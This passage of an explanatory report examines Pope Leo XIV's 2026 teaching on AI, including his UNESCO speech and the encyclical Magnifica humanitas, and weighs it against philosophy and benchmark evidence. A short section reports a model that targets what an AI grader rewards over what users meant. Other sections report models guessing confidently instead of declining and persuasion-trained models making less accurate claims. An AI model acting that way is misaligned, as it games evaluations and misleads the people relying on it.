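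The contrast also doesn't settle when a common rule becomes an imposition. Any common rule limits some local practice, and a government whose practice is limited can compare the rule to Babel. When Leo spoke of imposed ideologies, he did not distinguish them from universal standards. Yet he defended human rights that day, and some governments describe those as a foreign imposition. He would probably answer that human rights follow from a nature that all people share. That brings the argument back to what a human being is, and to the disagreement about how to ground the answer.

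### The test, and the end of the speech

Towards the end of the speech, Leo said the test of whether people mean what they say about dignity is the care they show "for the littlest and for the poor". He named unborn children, children in war zones, disabled people, the old, refugees and other migrants, and everyone whom others have "arrogantly excluded as unproductive". With the last group, he returned to the paradox about machines and people.

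The list would be uncomfortable for most governments, because those that restrict abortion are often strict about migrants, and many that welcome refugees allow abortion. Leo put all these groups under one principle, which made it difficult to quote him for one side only, although some outlets did so. Readers who reject his view of the unborn can still apply the test to everyone else on the list. The test is also easier to check than much of the speech, because it is easier to find out how a country treats disabled people or refugees than whether it has an upright will.

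He extended the test to the natural world. He said that everyone shares one earth and a common human nature, and that nobody can understand human beings by separating things that belong together, such as body and soul, or people's relations with each other and with their environment. Caring for creation must therefore include caring for society, which he described as the moral and relational environment in which people live. He summed this up by saying that cultivating the earth also means cultivating humanity.

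The Pope acknowledged that international institutions face a crisis of effectiveness and asked his audience to rebuild trust in them. He said governments should see dialogue as a way of looking for the good together, not as an obstacle to action. Nasz Dziennik reports that he distinguished this from a naive optimism that ignores difficulties. He asked for perseverance in the hope that good is always possible. In Christian teaching, this kind of hope rests on trust in God, but diplomats who have spent years on a stalled negotiation may recognise the attitude even if they don't share the belief.

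Leo also defended the place of religion in culture. He said that religious traditions help people ask where life comes from and where it ends, and discover the meaning of their existence. He had said earlier that AI can't answer such questions, and he believed religion was one place where people could look for answers. An atheist can agree that religions have kept people asking these questions for thousands of years and still think their answers are mistaken.

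He finished by thanking UNESCO's staff for building peace through the sciences and the arts. He also addressed young people in particular, saying they are closely watching what the present generation does.

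## How does the speech fit the Church's earlier and later teaching on AI?

Leo XIV's remarks on AI in Paris mostly restated his earlier teaching in new words for politicians and diplomats. Two days after his election, he had linked AI to his choice of name. He devoted *Magnifica humanitas* to it a year later and returned to it several times in the summer of 2026. About a month after the Paris speech, he became more specific, arguing against legal personhood for AI and calling for international institutions to oversee it.

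### From *Rerum novarum* to the papal name

Leo XIII published *Rerum novarum* ("Of new things") in 1891, when factories had drawn millions of people into cities to work long hours for low pay. He complained that a small number of very rich men had laid a yoke on the labouring poor. He defended private property against the socialists, but also said that workers could form associations, that a wage should be enough for a thrifty worker to live on, and that the state had a duty to protect the poor. Historians usually date the start of Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on work, property, the state and peace, to this encyclical.

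Leo XIV (2025) told the cardinals on 10 May 2025 that he had chosen his name mainly because Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum* addressed the social question during the first industrial revolution. He said the Church now offers its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI, which pose new challenges for human dignity and justice.

Leo XIV takes Leo XIII as his model. Leo XIII asked what factory owners owed their workers, without asking anyone to close the factories, and Leo XIV asks similar questions about AI.

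The comparison is limited, though, because a mill owner in 1891 needed his workers, who could put pressure on him by refusing to work. If an AI system can do the job, a strike loses much of its force, and the right to form a union protects people less. The older encyclical is therefore more useful for its principles than for its specific remedies.

The Church had addressed AI before Leo XIV became pope. In June 2024, Pope Francis told G7 leaders that AI was a fascinating and fearsome tool and that no machine should choose whether to take a human life. Two Vatican departments issued a note on AI, *Antiqua et nova*, in January 2025.

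### What *Magnifica humanitas* teaches

Leo signed his encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*. The following October, he summarised several of the encyclical's positions for a group of AI researchers, in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). The first is that the future of AI is not predetermined. People develop AI, so they are responsible for guiding its uses, changing them and, where necessary, rejecting them.

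In paragraph 99, Leo explains that he regards AI systems as tools because they have no experiences and no bodies, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love, work or friendship means. His argument at UNESCO about AI and the meaning of life relies on the same idea.

The encyclical calls on people to "disarm" artificial intelligence. Leo explained the word in his address at the launch, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He admitted that it was strong, and said he had chosen it to attract attention and awaken consciences. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he believes should serve everyone and which the Church has long wanted free of weapons. For Leo, disarming AI means freeing it from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death".

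Disarming in this sense covers much more than weapons. Hospital booking software that pushed poor patients to the back of the queue would need disarming too. This breadth makes the demand hard to enforce. Inspectors can count warheads and measure enriched uranium, but they can't count "logics", and nurses and secret police may use the same AI model.

Leo also uses "disarm" in a narrower sense that governments could write into a treaty. He told the researchers in October that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control, and that AI must be disarmed for this reason. He encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack people without a human decision. The word "informed" is important because an officer who approves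 a list of targets in twenty seconds is formally in control but can't know much about the people on it.

Leo's main concern about work is that people should not be valued only for what they produce. At the launch he explained Paul VI's phrase about the development of "each man and the whole man", an idea he used again at UNESCO. "Each" means that the digital transformation must not leave anyone at the margins, and "whole" means that nobody may reduce a person to productivity, cognitive performance or data. He said he had also heard very troubling accounts of algorithms that use prejudiced data and can block people's access to healthcare, employment and security. His concern therefore extends to people whose job applications a program rejects, as well as to those who lose their jobs.

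He treats concentrated power as a matter of justice. According to paragraph 161, justice now also depends on access to the benefits of innovation, including medical care, knowledge and opportunities. At the launch he said that people can build a future for the whole human family, and not for "a privileged few", only if AI designers work with the people their systems affect, and richer countries work with poorer ones. He was asking for a share in decisions about AI as well as in its profits.

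The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026) describes the encyclical as a call for robust regulation and for developers to work for the common good rather than profit.

Leo wanted more than restrictions. "Disarming, however, is not enough," he said at the launch. "We must build." He recalled the 2017 floods in northern Peru, where he was a missionary, and said they had taught him that rebuilding also means restoring trust. The encyclical's example is Nehemiah, who in the Bible gathers a discouraged people to repair the ruined walls of Jerusalem. Nehemiah is a hopeful counterpart to the builders of Babel, whom Leo discussed at UNESCO. Leo told his listeners not to fear AI but to keep asking what it does to human beings.

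### The launch with Christopher Olah

Christopher Olah was one of the speakers at the launch in the Vatican on 25 May 2026. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Fortune (2026) describes him as a self-declared atheist who leads the company's interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models.

In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed pressure to make money, stay at the front of research and serve geopolitical ends, as well as pride and ambition. He concluded that the world needs critics without these incentives, including the Church.

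His statement is useful evidence for the encyclical's view that developers need outside control, because he had no obvious interest in admitting that good intentions aren't enough. But Anthropic also benefited somewhat from appearing candid beside a popular pope, and a company can welcome critics without doing what they ask.

Olah suggested three questions on which he thought the world most needs to hear from the Church. The first was what the world owes the global poor if AI displaces human labour on a very large scale. He said that supporting displaced workers would be hard, but that sharing the gains between countries would be harder, because a few wealthy countries develop the technology and there is no mechanism for spreading its benefits. The second was what a good life for people and families would look like once AI is everywhere. The third was the nature of AI models, which he said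 remain partly mysterious even to the people who train them.

Leo thanked Olah and accepted, on the Church's behalf, what he called an invitation to walk together. He said the Church has no technical answers and does not want to displace the experts, but he thought it could contribute wisdom about human beings.

### What was already in place before Paris

Leo's earlier statements in 2026 make the Paris speeches look less like a departure. His January message for World Communications Day, the Church's annual day on the media, was about preserving human voices and faces. He returned to AI in June at Borgo Laudato Si', an ecological centre in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo, and in July in a message to AI for Good, a United Nations summit. In August he warned of "economic colonialism", a worry he repeated at UNESCO.

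Leo had already spoken to politicians and officials about AI in August. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers guidance to Catholic lawmakers as they address AI*, he told a group of legislators that the world needs "human intelligence enlightened by wisdom" and political authority guided by conscience. *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments* (Hale, 2026) reports his address on 28 August to the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, which works on public administration. He called it a serious problem that people are entrusting decisions about human life to machines, and asked whether humanity risked becoming a "victim of its own inventions".

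The closest precedent is Leo's address *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences (24 September 2026)*, given the day before he flew to Paris. He first described his hopes for AI, including better diagnosis and treatment of disease, stronger food and energy systems, and a deeper understanding of the universe. He then listed surveillance, manipulation, discrimination, cyber capabilities and autonomous weapons as dangers. He also quoted the encyclical on the enormous amounts of energy and water that AI systems use.

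He told the scientists that every technology reflects a particular understanding of the human person. A program that ranks job applicants by expected output, for example, is built on the assumption that output is what matters about them, even if its designers never discussed it. He added that the more power people have to change the world, the better they must be at discerning what serves human dignity. At the Élysée the next day, he called for education in this ethical discernment.

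Two of his best-known lines at UNESCO, about domination and about people discarded as unproductive, echo his address at the launch in May. In that address he also said that peace is at risk when technology weakens our critical sense, a concern close to the one behind "paradise of machines".

The main novelty was how Leo connected these ideas. At UNESCO, his paradox about machines and people combined two existing concerns, and his argument from birth made his case accessible to listeners who don't share his faith. At the Élysée, he took a phrase from Bernanos, a writer his French hosts would know. The speeches were less specific about policy than the encyclical.

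### After Paris

In his *General Audience of 30 September 2026*, the weekly talk to pilgrims in St Peter's Square, Leo summed up the trip in the word "rebirth" and took the restored Notre-Dame as its symbol. The Church, the state, public institutions and civil society had worked together on the cathedral, and he said that such cooperation for the common good should be normal. He described cooperation based on human dignity as his message to both the French authorities and UNESCO. He did not mention AI, which news reports had put first, so he seems to have regarded it as one application of a wider message.

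Leo returned to AI on 30 October, when he spoke to researchers and other experts at the Vatican. The meeting's sponsors were the Pontifical Academy for Life, which the Associated Press calls the Vatican's bioethics think tank, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Leo told the guests that people know which direction to take but are not doing enough to move forward. He said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control. This is closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than his remarks at the Élysée about people's dependence on machines.

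He also rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood. A legal person, such as a company, can own property, sign contracts and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the European Commission consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, which would make the robots liable for damage they cause. Leo objected that legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave victims to confront "a faceless entity".

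Suppose a program wrongly refuses a woman an operation. If the law treats the program as the wrongdoer, the hospital and the developer can both blame it, and she has to sue something that has no money and no conscience. Lawmakers could require such systems to be insured, and she might then receive compensation, but the people who chose the program would still have less reason to explain or change their decision.

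Some people want rights for AI because they think AI systems may have experiences that matter. Leo's point about responsibility does not address this reason. The law could forbid people to mistreat an AI system and still hold its maker liable for harm it causes, much as it forbids cruelty to dogs and holds owners liable for bites. To reject rights of this kind, Leo has to rely on the claim in paragraph 99 that AI feels neither joy nor pain.

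Olah had raised a difficulty for that claim at the launch. He said his team finds internal states in AI models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he did not know what this meant. A defender of paragraph 99 can reply that a state may work like fear, by making a system avoid something, without the system feeling afraid. This reply makes Olah's findings compatible with the encyclical but doesn't show that the encyclical is right. Leo writes with more certainty than Olah thinks the research allows.

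Leo ended by saying that people already know many of the ethical principles for AI but lack institutions, especially effective international ones, that can put them into practice. He called this perhaps the most urgent challenge. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. At UNESCO he had asked his audience to rebuild trust in international institutions, and here he described what such institutions should do about AI.

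### How much authority these statements have

Catholics do not regard all papal statements as equally binding. An encyclical is among the most authoritative documents a pope ordinarily issues, though Catholics do not normally regard it as infallible. The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, taught that Catholics owe a "religious submission" of mind and will even to papal teaching that is not infallible. The council told them to judge how firmly a pope means a teaching by the kind of document he uses, how often he repeats the teaching and how he expresses it.

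As an encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* has more authority than either Paris speech or earlier Vatican documents on AI. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, a commentary on the site ecumenism.net, contrasts it with *Antiqua et nova*, which came from Vatican departments, and says that the encyclical carries the full weight of the Church's social teaching. A speech to diplomats is written for a particular occasion, but the Paris speeches gain some authority because Leo repeated in them, for a new audience, what he had already taught in the encyclical.

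A statement's authority depends on its content as well as the type of document it appears in. Catholic theologians distinguish moral principles from prudential judgements, which are about how to apply those principles in particular circumstances. A Catholic who denied that every person has equal dignity would be rejecting a central teaching of the Church. Her faith leaves her much freer to disagree with the Pope on political questions, such as whether a new international institution would govern AI well. His statement that AI systems use enormous amounts of energy and water is a factual claim, so its truth depends on measurements rather than on his authority.

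The Church's teaching on AI does not bind people outside the Church, and most of the governments at UNESCO had no religious reason to defer to the Pope. He could influence them by persuading them directly or by persuading their Catholic voters.

### Criticism of the papal position

The researchers who came to the Vatican in October were mostly favourable. In *Report from the Vatican* (2026), Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, calls Leo by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders and endorses all five points he made that day. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership", according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*. Their praise shows that Leo's position makes sense to people who know the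 technology. But it is weak evidence of opinion in the field as a whole, because Tegmark's institute sponsored the meeting and Marcus already thought that AI was on the wrong path.

Some of the main objections to Leo's position predate his encyclical. The American technology investor Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that a more advanced AI could have prevented. He regards appeals to caution as dangerous in themselves.

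Leo can reply that he wants to direct AI and doesn't oppose progress as such. He told the Academy of Sciences that he hopes for medical breakthroughs, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not obviously deprive any patient of a cure. But he prefers reliable systems to powerful ones, and testing takes time, so some people may die while they wait for a treatment that turns out to be safe. Most countries accept this risk with new medicines because untested ones have also killed people. Whether they should accept it with AI depends on how dangerous the systems are, and we can't determine that from Leo's principles or Andreessen's.

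An economist could object to the demand that developers put the common good before profit. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. He thought a manager who spends the owners' money on social causes is in effect taxing them without being elected. On this view, an AI company serves people best by selling them what they want, and elected governments should deal with any harm.

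Friedman, however, said that companies must stay within the rules of the game, and Leo's complaint is partly that AI does not yet have adequate rules. The two men could therefore agree on some regulation, but they would still disagree about what a company owes people once it has obeyed the law. Olah's remarks give Friedman some practical support, because a company that gives up profit by itself may lose ground to a less scrupulous rival. Leo's call for regulation is likely to achieve more than an appeal to developers' consciences, since rules would bind the rival too.

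Catholics have also criticised papal hopes for international institutions. When Benedict XVI called for a world political authority in his 2009 encyclical *Caritas in veritate*, the American Catholic writer George Weigel complained that the document gave no insight into how such an authority would work. A critic could also argue for national rules on AI from the Catholic social principle of subsidiarity, under which larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do well.

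The principle also supports Leo where smaller bodies cannot do the job. A small country can regulate its own hospitals, but it has little power over a foreign company whose AI system half its citizens use. Leo also asked for less than Benedict did, because states can agree on common standards and independent inspections without setting up a world authority. Weigel's complaint still applies in part, because Leo listed what the institutions should do but not who would pay for them or what they could do if a powerful state refused to cooperate.

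## Is AI intelligent, and can it tell people what is true or what life means?

By late 2026 AI systems could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so Leo XIV's remark at UNESCO that they can "correlate data" leaves out much of what they do. His claim that they cannot answer questions about the meaning of life rests on a separate idea, that only someone who has lived can answer them, which is open to dispute. Leo also said that AI makes the spread of falsehood worse, and the evidence partly supports him. Some leading models often guess when they lack the information to answer, but experiments show that people can use AI to correct false beliefs as well as to spread them.

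### The argument about meaning

Leo's argument took up only a few lines of the speech. With its unstated step added, it runs like this:

1. Questions about the meaning of human life are rooted in lived experience.
2. AI systems have no lived experience.
3. Only someone with lived experience can answer a question that is rooted in it.
4. So AI systems cannot answer questions about the meaning of human life.

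Most people would accept that AI systems have no lived experience, although Christopher Olah's remarks at the launch of the encyclical show that some researchers are less sure. The argument relies mainly on an unstated step, and whether that step holds depends on what "rooted in" means.

Leo may have meant that people ask about meaning because of what they have been through. A being that had never lost anything would have no reason to ask why there is loss. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that answering the question requires the same experience. A male obstetrician, for example, can answer most of a patient's questions about labour without having been through it.

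He may instead have meant that the evidence for an answer comes from experience. Someone has to spend a life chasing money to find out whether it satisfies. But people write down what they learn, and AI developers train their models on those records, so a model could draw on the diaries of thousands of wealthy people who were disappointed. The Church itself does not require advisers to have had the experience they advise on, since most Catholic priests are celibate and still counsel married couples. Leo could reply that a priest has experienced love and loss in other ways, while a chatbot has not experienced them at all.

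A thought experiment by the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson helps Leo's argument. Mary, a scientist, knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like, which she could not learn from her books. Records of grief may similarly leave out what grief is like. Yet Mary could answer most questions about red correctly before she left the room, so her lack of experience did not make those answers wrong.

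Leo is clearly right if he means that nobody can answer the question of life's meaning for someone else. Viktor Frankl, an Austrian psychiatrist who survived the Nazi concentration camps, wrote that life puts this question to each person, who can answer only by taking responsibility for his or her own life. Leo said something similar in December 2025, when he distinguished access to vast amounts of data from the ability to derive meaning and value from it. He said that this ability requires a willingness to confront "the mystery and core questions of our existence". A woman who asks a chatbot what her life is for, and does nothing with the reply, has not yet answered the question, even if the reply was good.

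On this reading, though, a friend or a pope can't answer it for her either, so the limit isn't specific to AI. The reading fits the line that followed in the speech, that human beings cannot live without meaning, because Leo was describing a need that people can't meet by looking something up. Crónica Viva's *Papa León XIV* (2026) includes that line, which many English reports left out.

### The Vatican's fuller case

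The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, published in 2025 before Leo's election, makes the case at greater length. Like Leo's later UNESCO speech, it begins its argument with the word "intelligence". The American computer scientist John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 workshop that launched AI research, defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human.

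The Vatican objects that this definition covers only performance. It makes the same complaint about the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The test measures performance on particular intellectual tasks, not how the machine produces its responses. The Vatican concludes that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks "but not the ability to think".

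Its own account of thinking comes from Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished two sides of human intelligence. *Ratio* is reasoning step by step towards a judgement, and *intellectus* is the inward grasp of a truth. A student uses *ratio* when she works through a geometry proof line by line, and *intellectus* when she suddenly sees why the theorem has to be true.

The Vatican adds that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, and that people develop it by growing up among others. An artisan can see in a block of wood a form that nobody else sees, and a friend may know the right thing to say. People learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. A machine that learns from data has none of these experiences, so the Vatican regards AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

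Much of this is persuasive as a description of people, but it is weaker as an argument about machines. A definition of intelligence that includes bodily life and love of the good rules AI out before anyone has looked at what it can do. A critic can accept the definition and still ask what AI is unable to do as a result. The Vatican's examples are that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships. The word "currently" suggests a limit of the technology as of January 2025, but the rest of the argument implies that the limit is permanent.

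Aquinas also poses a problem for the argument about bodies, because he taught that angels have intellects but no bodies. If intelligence doesn't always require a body, AI's lack of one shows only that it doesn't have *human* intelligence, which few people would deny. To show that AI has no intelligence at all, the Vatican must also rely on its belief that the intellect belongs to a spiritual soul, which engineers cannot build. People who think the brain produces the mind will not accept this.

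Engineers can, however, give an AI system a kind of body. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a November report from a firm that tests AI models, includes an early test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75, and the firm is adding harder tasks because models from both companies can already do most of the basic ones. A robot with a camera and a gripper gets sensory input, which the Vatican lists among the things that shape human intelligence, but nobody has shown that such a robot feels cold, tiredness or distress.

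### The case for judging intelligence by performance

Many philosophers and computer scientists would reject the Vatican's starting point. Functionalism, which the American philosopher Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s, is the theory that a state counts as mental because of the role it plays, not the material it is made of. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature wince, protect the injured part and want the feeling to stop. Similarly, a coin, a banknote and an entry in a bank's computer are all money because of what people can do with them.

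If functionalism about the mind is right, a machine whose states played the same roles as human beliefs and inferences would literally believe and infer. The Vatican uses "functionalist" in a different sense, to describe the habit of valuing people by the work they can do. A functionalist about the mind can agree with Leo that this habit is wrong.

In 1950, Alan Turing responded to an objection close to Leo's. The British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that no machine would equal the brain until it could write a sonnet out of emotions it felt. Turing replied that nobody can observe another person's feelings either. People credit others with thought based on their behavior, and he saw no reason to hold machines to a stricter standard.

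His reply is weaker when applied to today's chatbots than it was in 1950. We have evidence of other people's minds beyond their behaviour, since they have brains like ours and were once children. A model that has learned from billions of human sentences will write like someone with feelings whether or not it has any, so its writing is weaker evidence that it does.

The American philosopher John Searle offered a different objection in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to send back perfect answers. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding. Functionalists answer that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules, does understand. Philosophers still disagree.

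One can also treat the two questions separately. Someone who judges intelligence by performance can agree that the best AI systems are intelligent and still think that they experience nothing. Leo can accept that they are intelligent in this sense without weakening his argument, which requires only that they experience nothing.

The more direct challenge to Leo is that a system without experience might still produce a sound answer. The American philosopher Susan Wolf holds that a life is meaningful when a person loves things that are worth loving and does something about it. If she is right, her view is still true when it appears in a chatbot's reply. Suppose a retired bus driver asks a chatbot whether his forty years of driving were wasted. The reply includes a question about which passengers he remembers, and he thinks of a boy who took the same bus to hospital every week. He may come away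 with an answer that is true and better than the one he had before.

The chatbot can't honestly offer the retired driver testimony. If another retired driver tells him that she felt the same and that the feeling passed, her own life is evidence for what she says. A chatbot that told him this would be deceiving him. The Vatican similarly argues that AI can simulate empathy but not have it. This supports the claim that AI cannot give one valuable kind of answer, which is narrower than Leo's claim.

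### What AI's mathematics shows

Developers train a language model largely by having it predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. This is a search for patterns in data, so Leo's phrase fairly describes how such a model begins. The Vatican similarly wrote that most present-day AI systems rely on statistical inference rather than logical deduction.

This is out of date as an account of what the systems can now do. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in September 2026, OpenAI reported that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and had helped solve long-standing open problems. In October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a 2002 claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. A version exists for Lean, a program that checks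 each step of a proof against the rules of logic. In a post called *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof used a completely new construction.

An older problem shows why this is more than correlation. In 1919 the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya noticed a pattern in how many prime factors whole numbers have, and guessed that it would always hold. It holds for every number anyone could have checked by hand, so looking for patterns alone would have given excellent reason to believe it. But it first fails at 906,150,257. A proof rules out such surprises because each line follows from the lines before it. The AI system that found the October proof produced a correct deduction, whatever happened inside it.

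A defender of the Vatican's account could say that the system produced the steps of reasoning (*ratio*) without grasping the truth (*intellectus*). No test can refute this, because the grasp is inward. But if a system can invent a new construction without any inward grasp, then people don't need that grasp to make discoveries in mathematics, and the defender has to explain why it is essential elsewhere.

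One possible explanation is that a computer program such as Lean can check whether a mathematical proof is valid, and developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. No program can check whether a man should forgive his father or what his illness means, so success on checkable problems is weak evidence that a model can answer these questions. It is no evidence that the model experiences anything, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what its author felt.

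The Vatican complained that the Turing test leaves out abstraction, emotions, creativity, and aesthetic, moral and religious sensibility. AI's mathematical work in 2026 makes it hard to claim that machines lack abstraction and creativity, but it doesn't affect the case that they lack the other qualities.

Secular writers have noticed a similar gap. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence but very low wisdom. He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also finds it good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the person meant.

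This resembles Leo's contrast between information and wisdom, but Mowshowitz is describing a practical skill. He hopes for "artificial wisdom", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has promised that the next releases will be nicer to work with. Better models may be wiser if wisdom means understanding what people need, but no model will have wisdom if it requires having lived, as Leo believes.

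### Does AI make the truth harder to find?

Leo said that AI "amplifies this problem", but most English reports did not make clear which problem he meant. Gondola's *XIV.Leó pápa a fiatalok megóvását szorgalmazta a mesterséges intelligenciával szemben* (2026), a Hungarian report, quotes the preceding sentence. In it, Leo said that multiplying channels of communication without a shared ethical basis risks spreading false information and empty talk. His claim about AI is therefore conditional. He blamed people who communicate without common standards and said that AI makes the results worse.

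AI can do this without anyone intending it. The Vatican warned in 2025 about "hallucination", when a system produces something that looks real but isn't. Artificial Analysis measures a version of this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on a broad range of topics. The test's "hallucination rate" is based only on the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and is the share of those where it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting.

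A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Only Claude Fable 5.2 got more of the questions right than Astra did. The rate describes what Astra does with the remainder. The figures in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, make the difference easier to see, because they include both accuracy and hallucination rates for models of that time. For every hundred questions, they work out roughly as follows:

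| Model (late 2025) | Right | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, but it also gave more than twice as many false answers. When they did answer, both models were right about equally often, a little over 40% of the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku usually declined to answer when it couldn't answer correctly. A student who copied down all of GPT-5's answers would have had more true answers and many more false ones, with no way to tell them apart.

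The questions are hard, so a model is wrong less often in everyday use than it is on these questions. The results are more useful for judging whether a model's confidence is a sign that it is right. They support Leo's remark that having more information doesn't make people wiser, since a model can contain a great deal of information and still give little indication of when its answers are unreliable.

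But the measurements show that developers can change this behaviour. *AA-Omniscience* warns against evaluations that reward guessing. A benchmark that counts only correct answers gives developers an incentive to build models that guess, much as a school exam with no penalty for wrong answers teaches pupils to fill in every box. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a significant drop in hallucinations in September for the model that came before GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October Artificial Analysis measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Such a wide range among leading models suggests that frequent guessing is avoidable and that some companies tolerate it. This fits Leo's wider view that people are responsible for what AI becomes.

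The Vatican considered deliberate deception more troubling than honest error. It feared that fake images, video and audio would lead people to question everything and lose trust, and that "polarization and conflict will only grow". Text can also deceive, and researchers have measured how much AI systems can change people's minds in conversation.

In the largest such study, published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models and compared their opinions before and after. They tested 19 models on 707 issues and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and telling it to use a particular strategy, such as packing in facts and evidence, increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the message to the individual had a much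 smaller effect. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

This is the best evidence for Leo's claim. It suggests that a campaign or government that trains a model only to persuade people will probably get one that says more false things, even if nobody asks it to lie. It also fits his complaint about quantity, because the models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information.

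Another experiment in *Science*, however, found that talking to an AI model could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to describe it and explain why they believed it. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the theory, while others talked to it about an unrelated subject. In the first group, belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

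So the same ability to assemble facts quickly can mislead people or correct them, depending on what the people in charge of the model ask it to do. Leo's condition about a shared ethical basis is therefore the important part of his claim. The Vatican's prediction that conflict "will only grow" is too strong, because it does not allow for uses like the one Costello and his colleagues tested.

Neither experiment shows which effect is larger in ordinary life. The participants had agreed to talk to an AI system, but outside a study, a convinced conspiracy theorist may never ask one to challenge his beliefs. Both studies also used models that are now old. To find out whether AI has made the public worse informed overall, researchers would have to compare the beliefs of similar people who do and don't use it over several years, which is difficult now that more than a billion people use it.

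## Are people being judged by efficiency and discarded because of AI?

By late 2026 AI had not put large numbers of people out of work, though young Americans were finding fewer jobs in occupations where it can do many of the tasks. At UNESCO, Leo XIV made a broader claim, that societies value people by what they produce and cast aside those they judge unproductive. Many readers took him to mean that AI makes this worse. There is some evidence for both claims. His view that it is wrong to measure people this way is a moral judgement, which employment figures can't confirm or refute.

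Leo did not say that AI was causing people to neglect human dignity for the sake of efficiency. That link comes partly from press coverage. Arocho Esteves begins by saying that people are doing this "in the era of AI", and The Tablet similarly writes of "the age of artificial intelligence".

### Pope Francis's "throwaway culture"

Before chatbots, Pope Francis made the same complaint about what he called the "throwaway culture", which treats people as disposable once they are no longer useful. In a June 2013 talk to pilgrims about wasted food, he said that people were also losing respect for human life, especially the lives of the poor and disabled. He said people in this culture regarded unborn children as "not yet useful" and old people as no longer useful.

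Later that year, in *Evangelii gaudium* ("The joy of the Gospel"), Francis distinguished discarding people from exploiting them. A landlord who overcharges his tenants exploits them, but he still needs their rent. An old man sleeping in a doorway has been discarded, because nobody needs anything from him. Francis complained that such a man's death from cold would not make the news, while a two-point fall in the stock market would.

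Because the standard is usefulness, the idea covers anyone who falls short of it, whether or not they ever had a job. This is why Leo could list unborn children, disabled people and refugees alongside people "excluded as unproductive", in the passage The Catholic Herald quotes in full.

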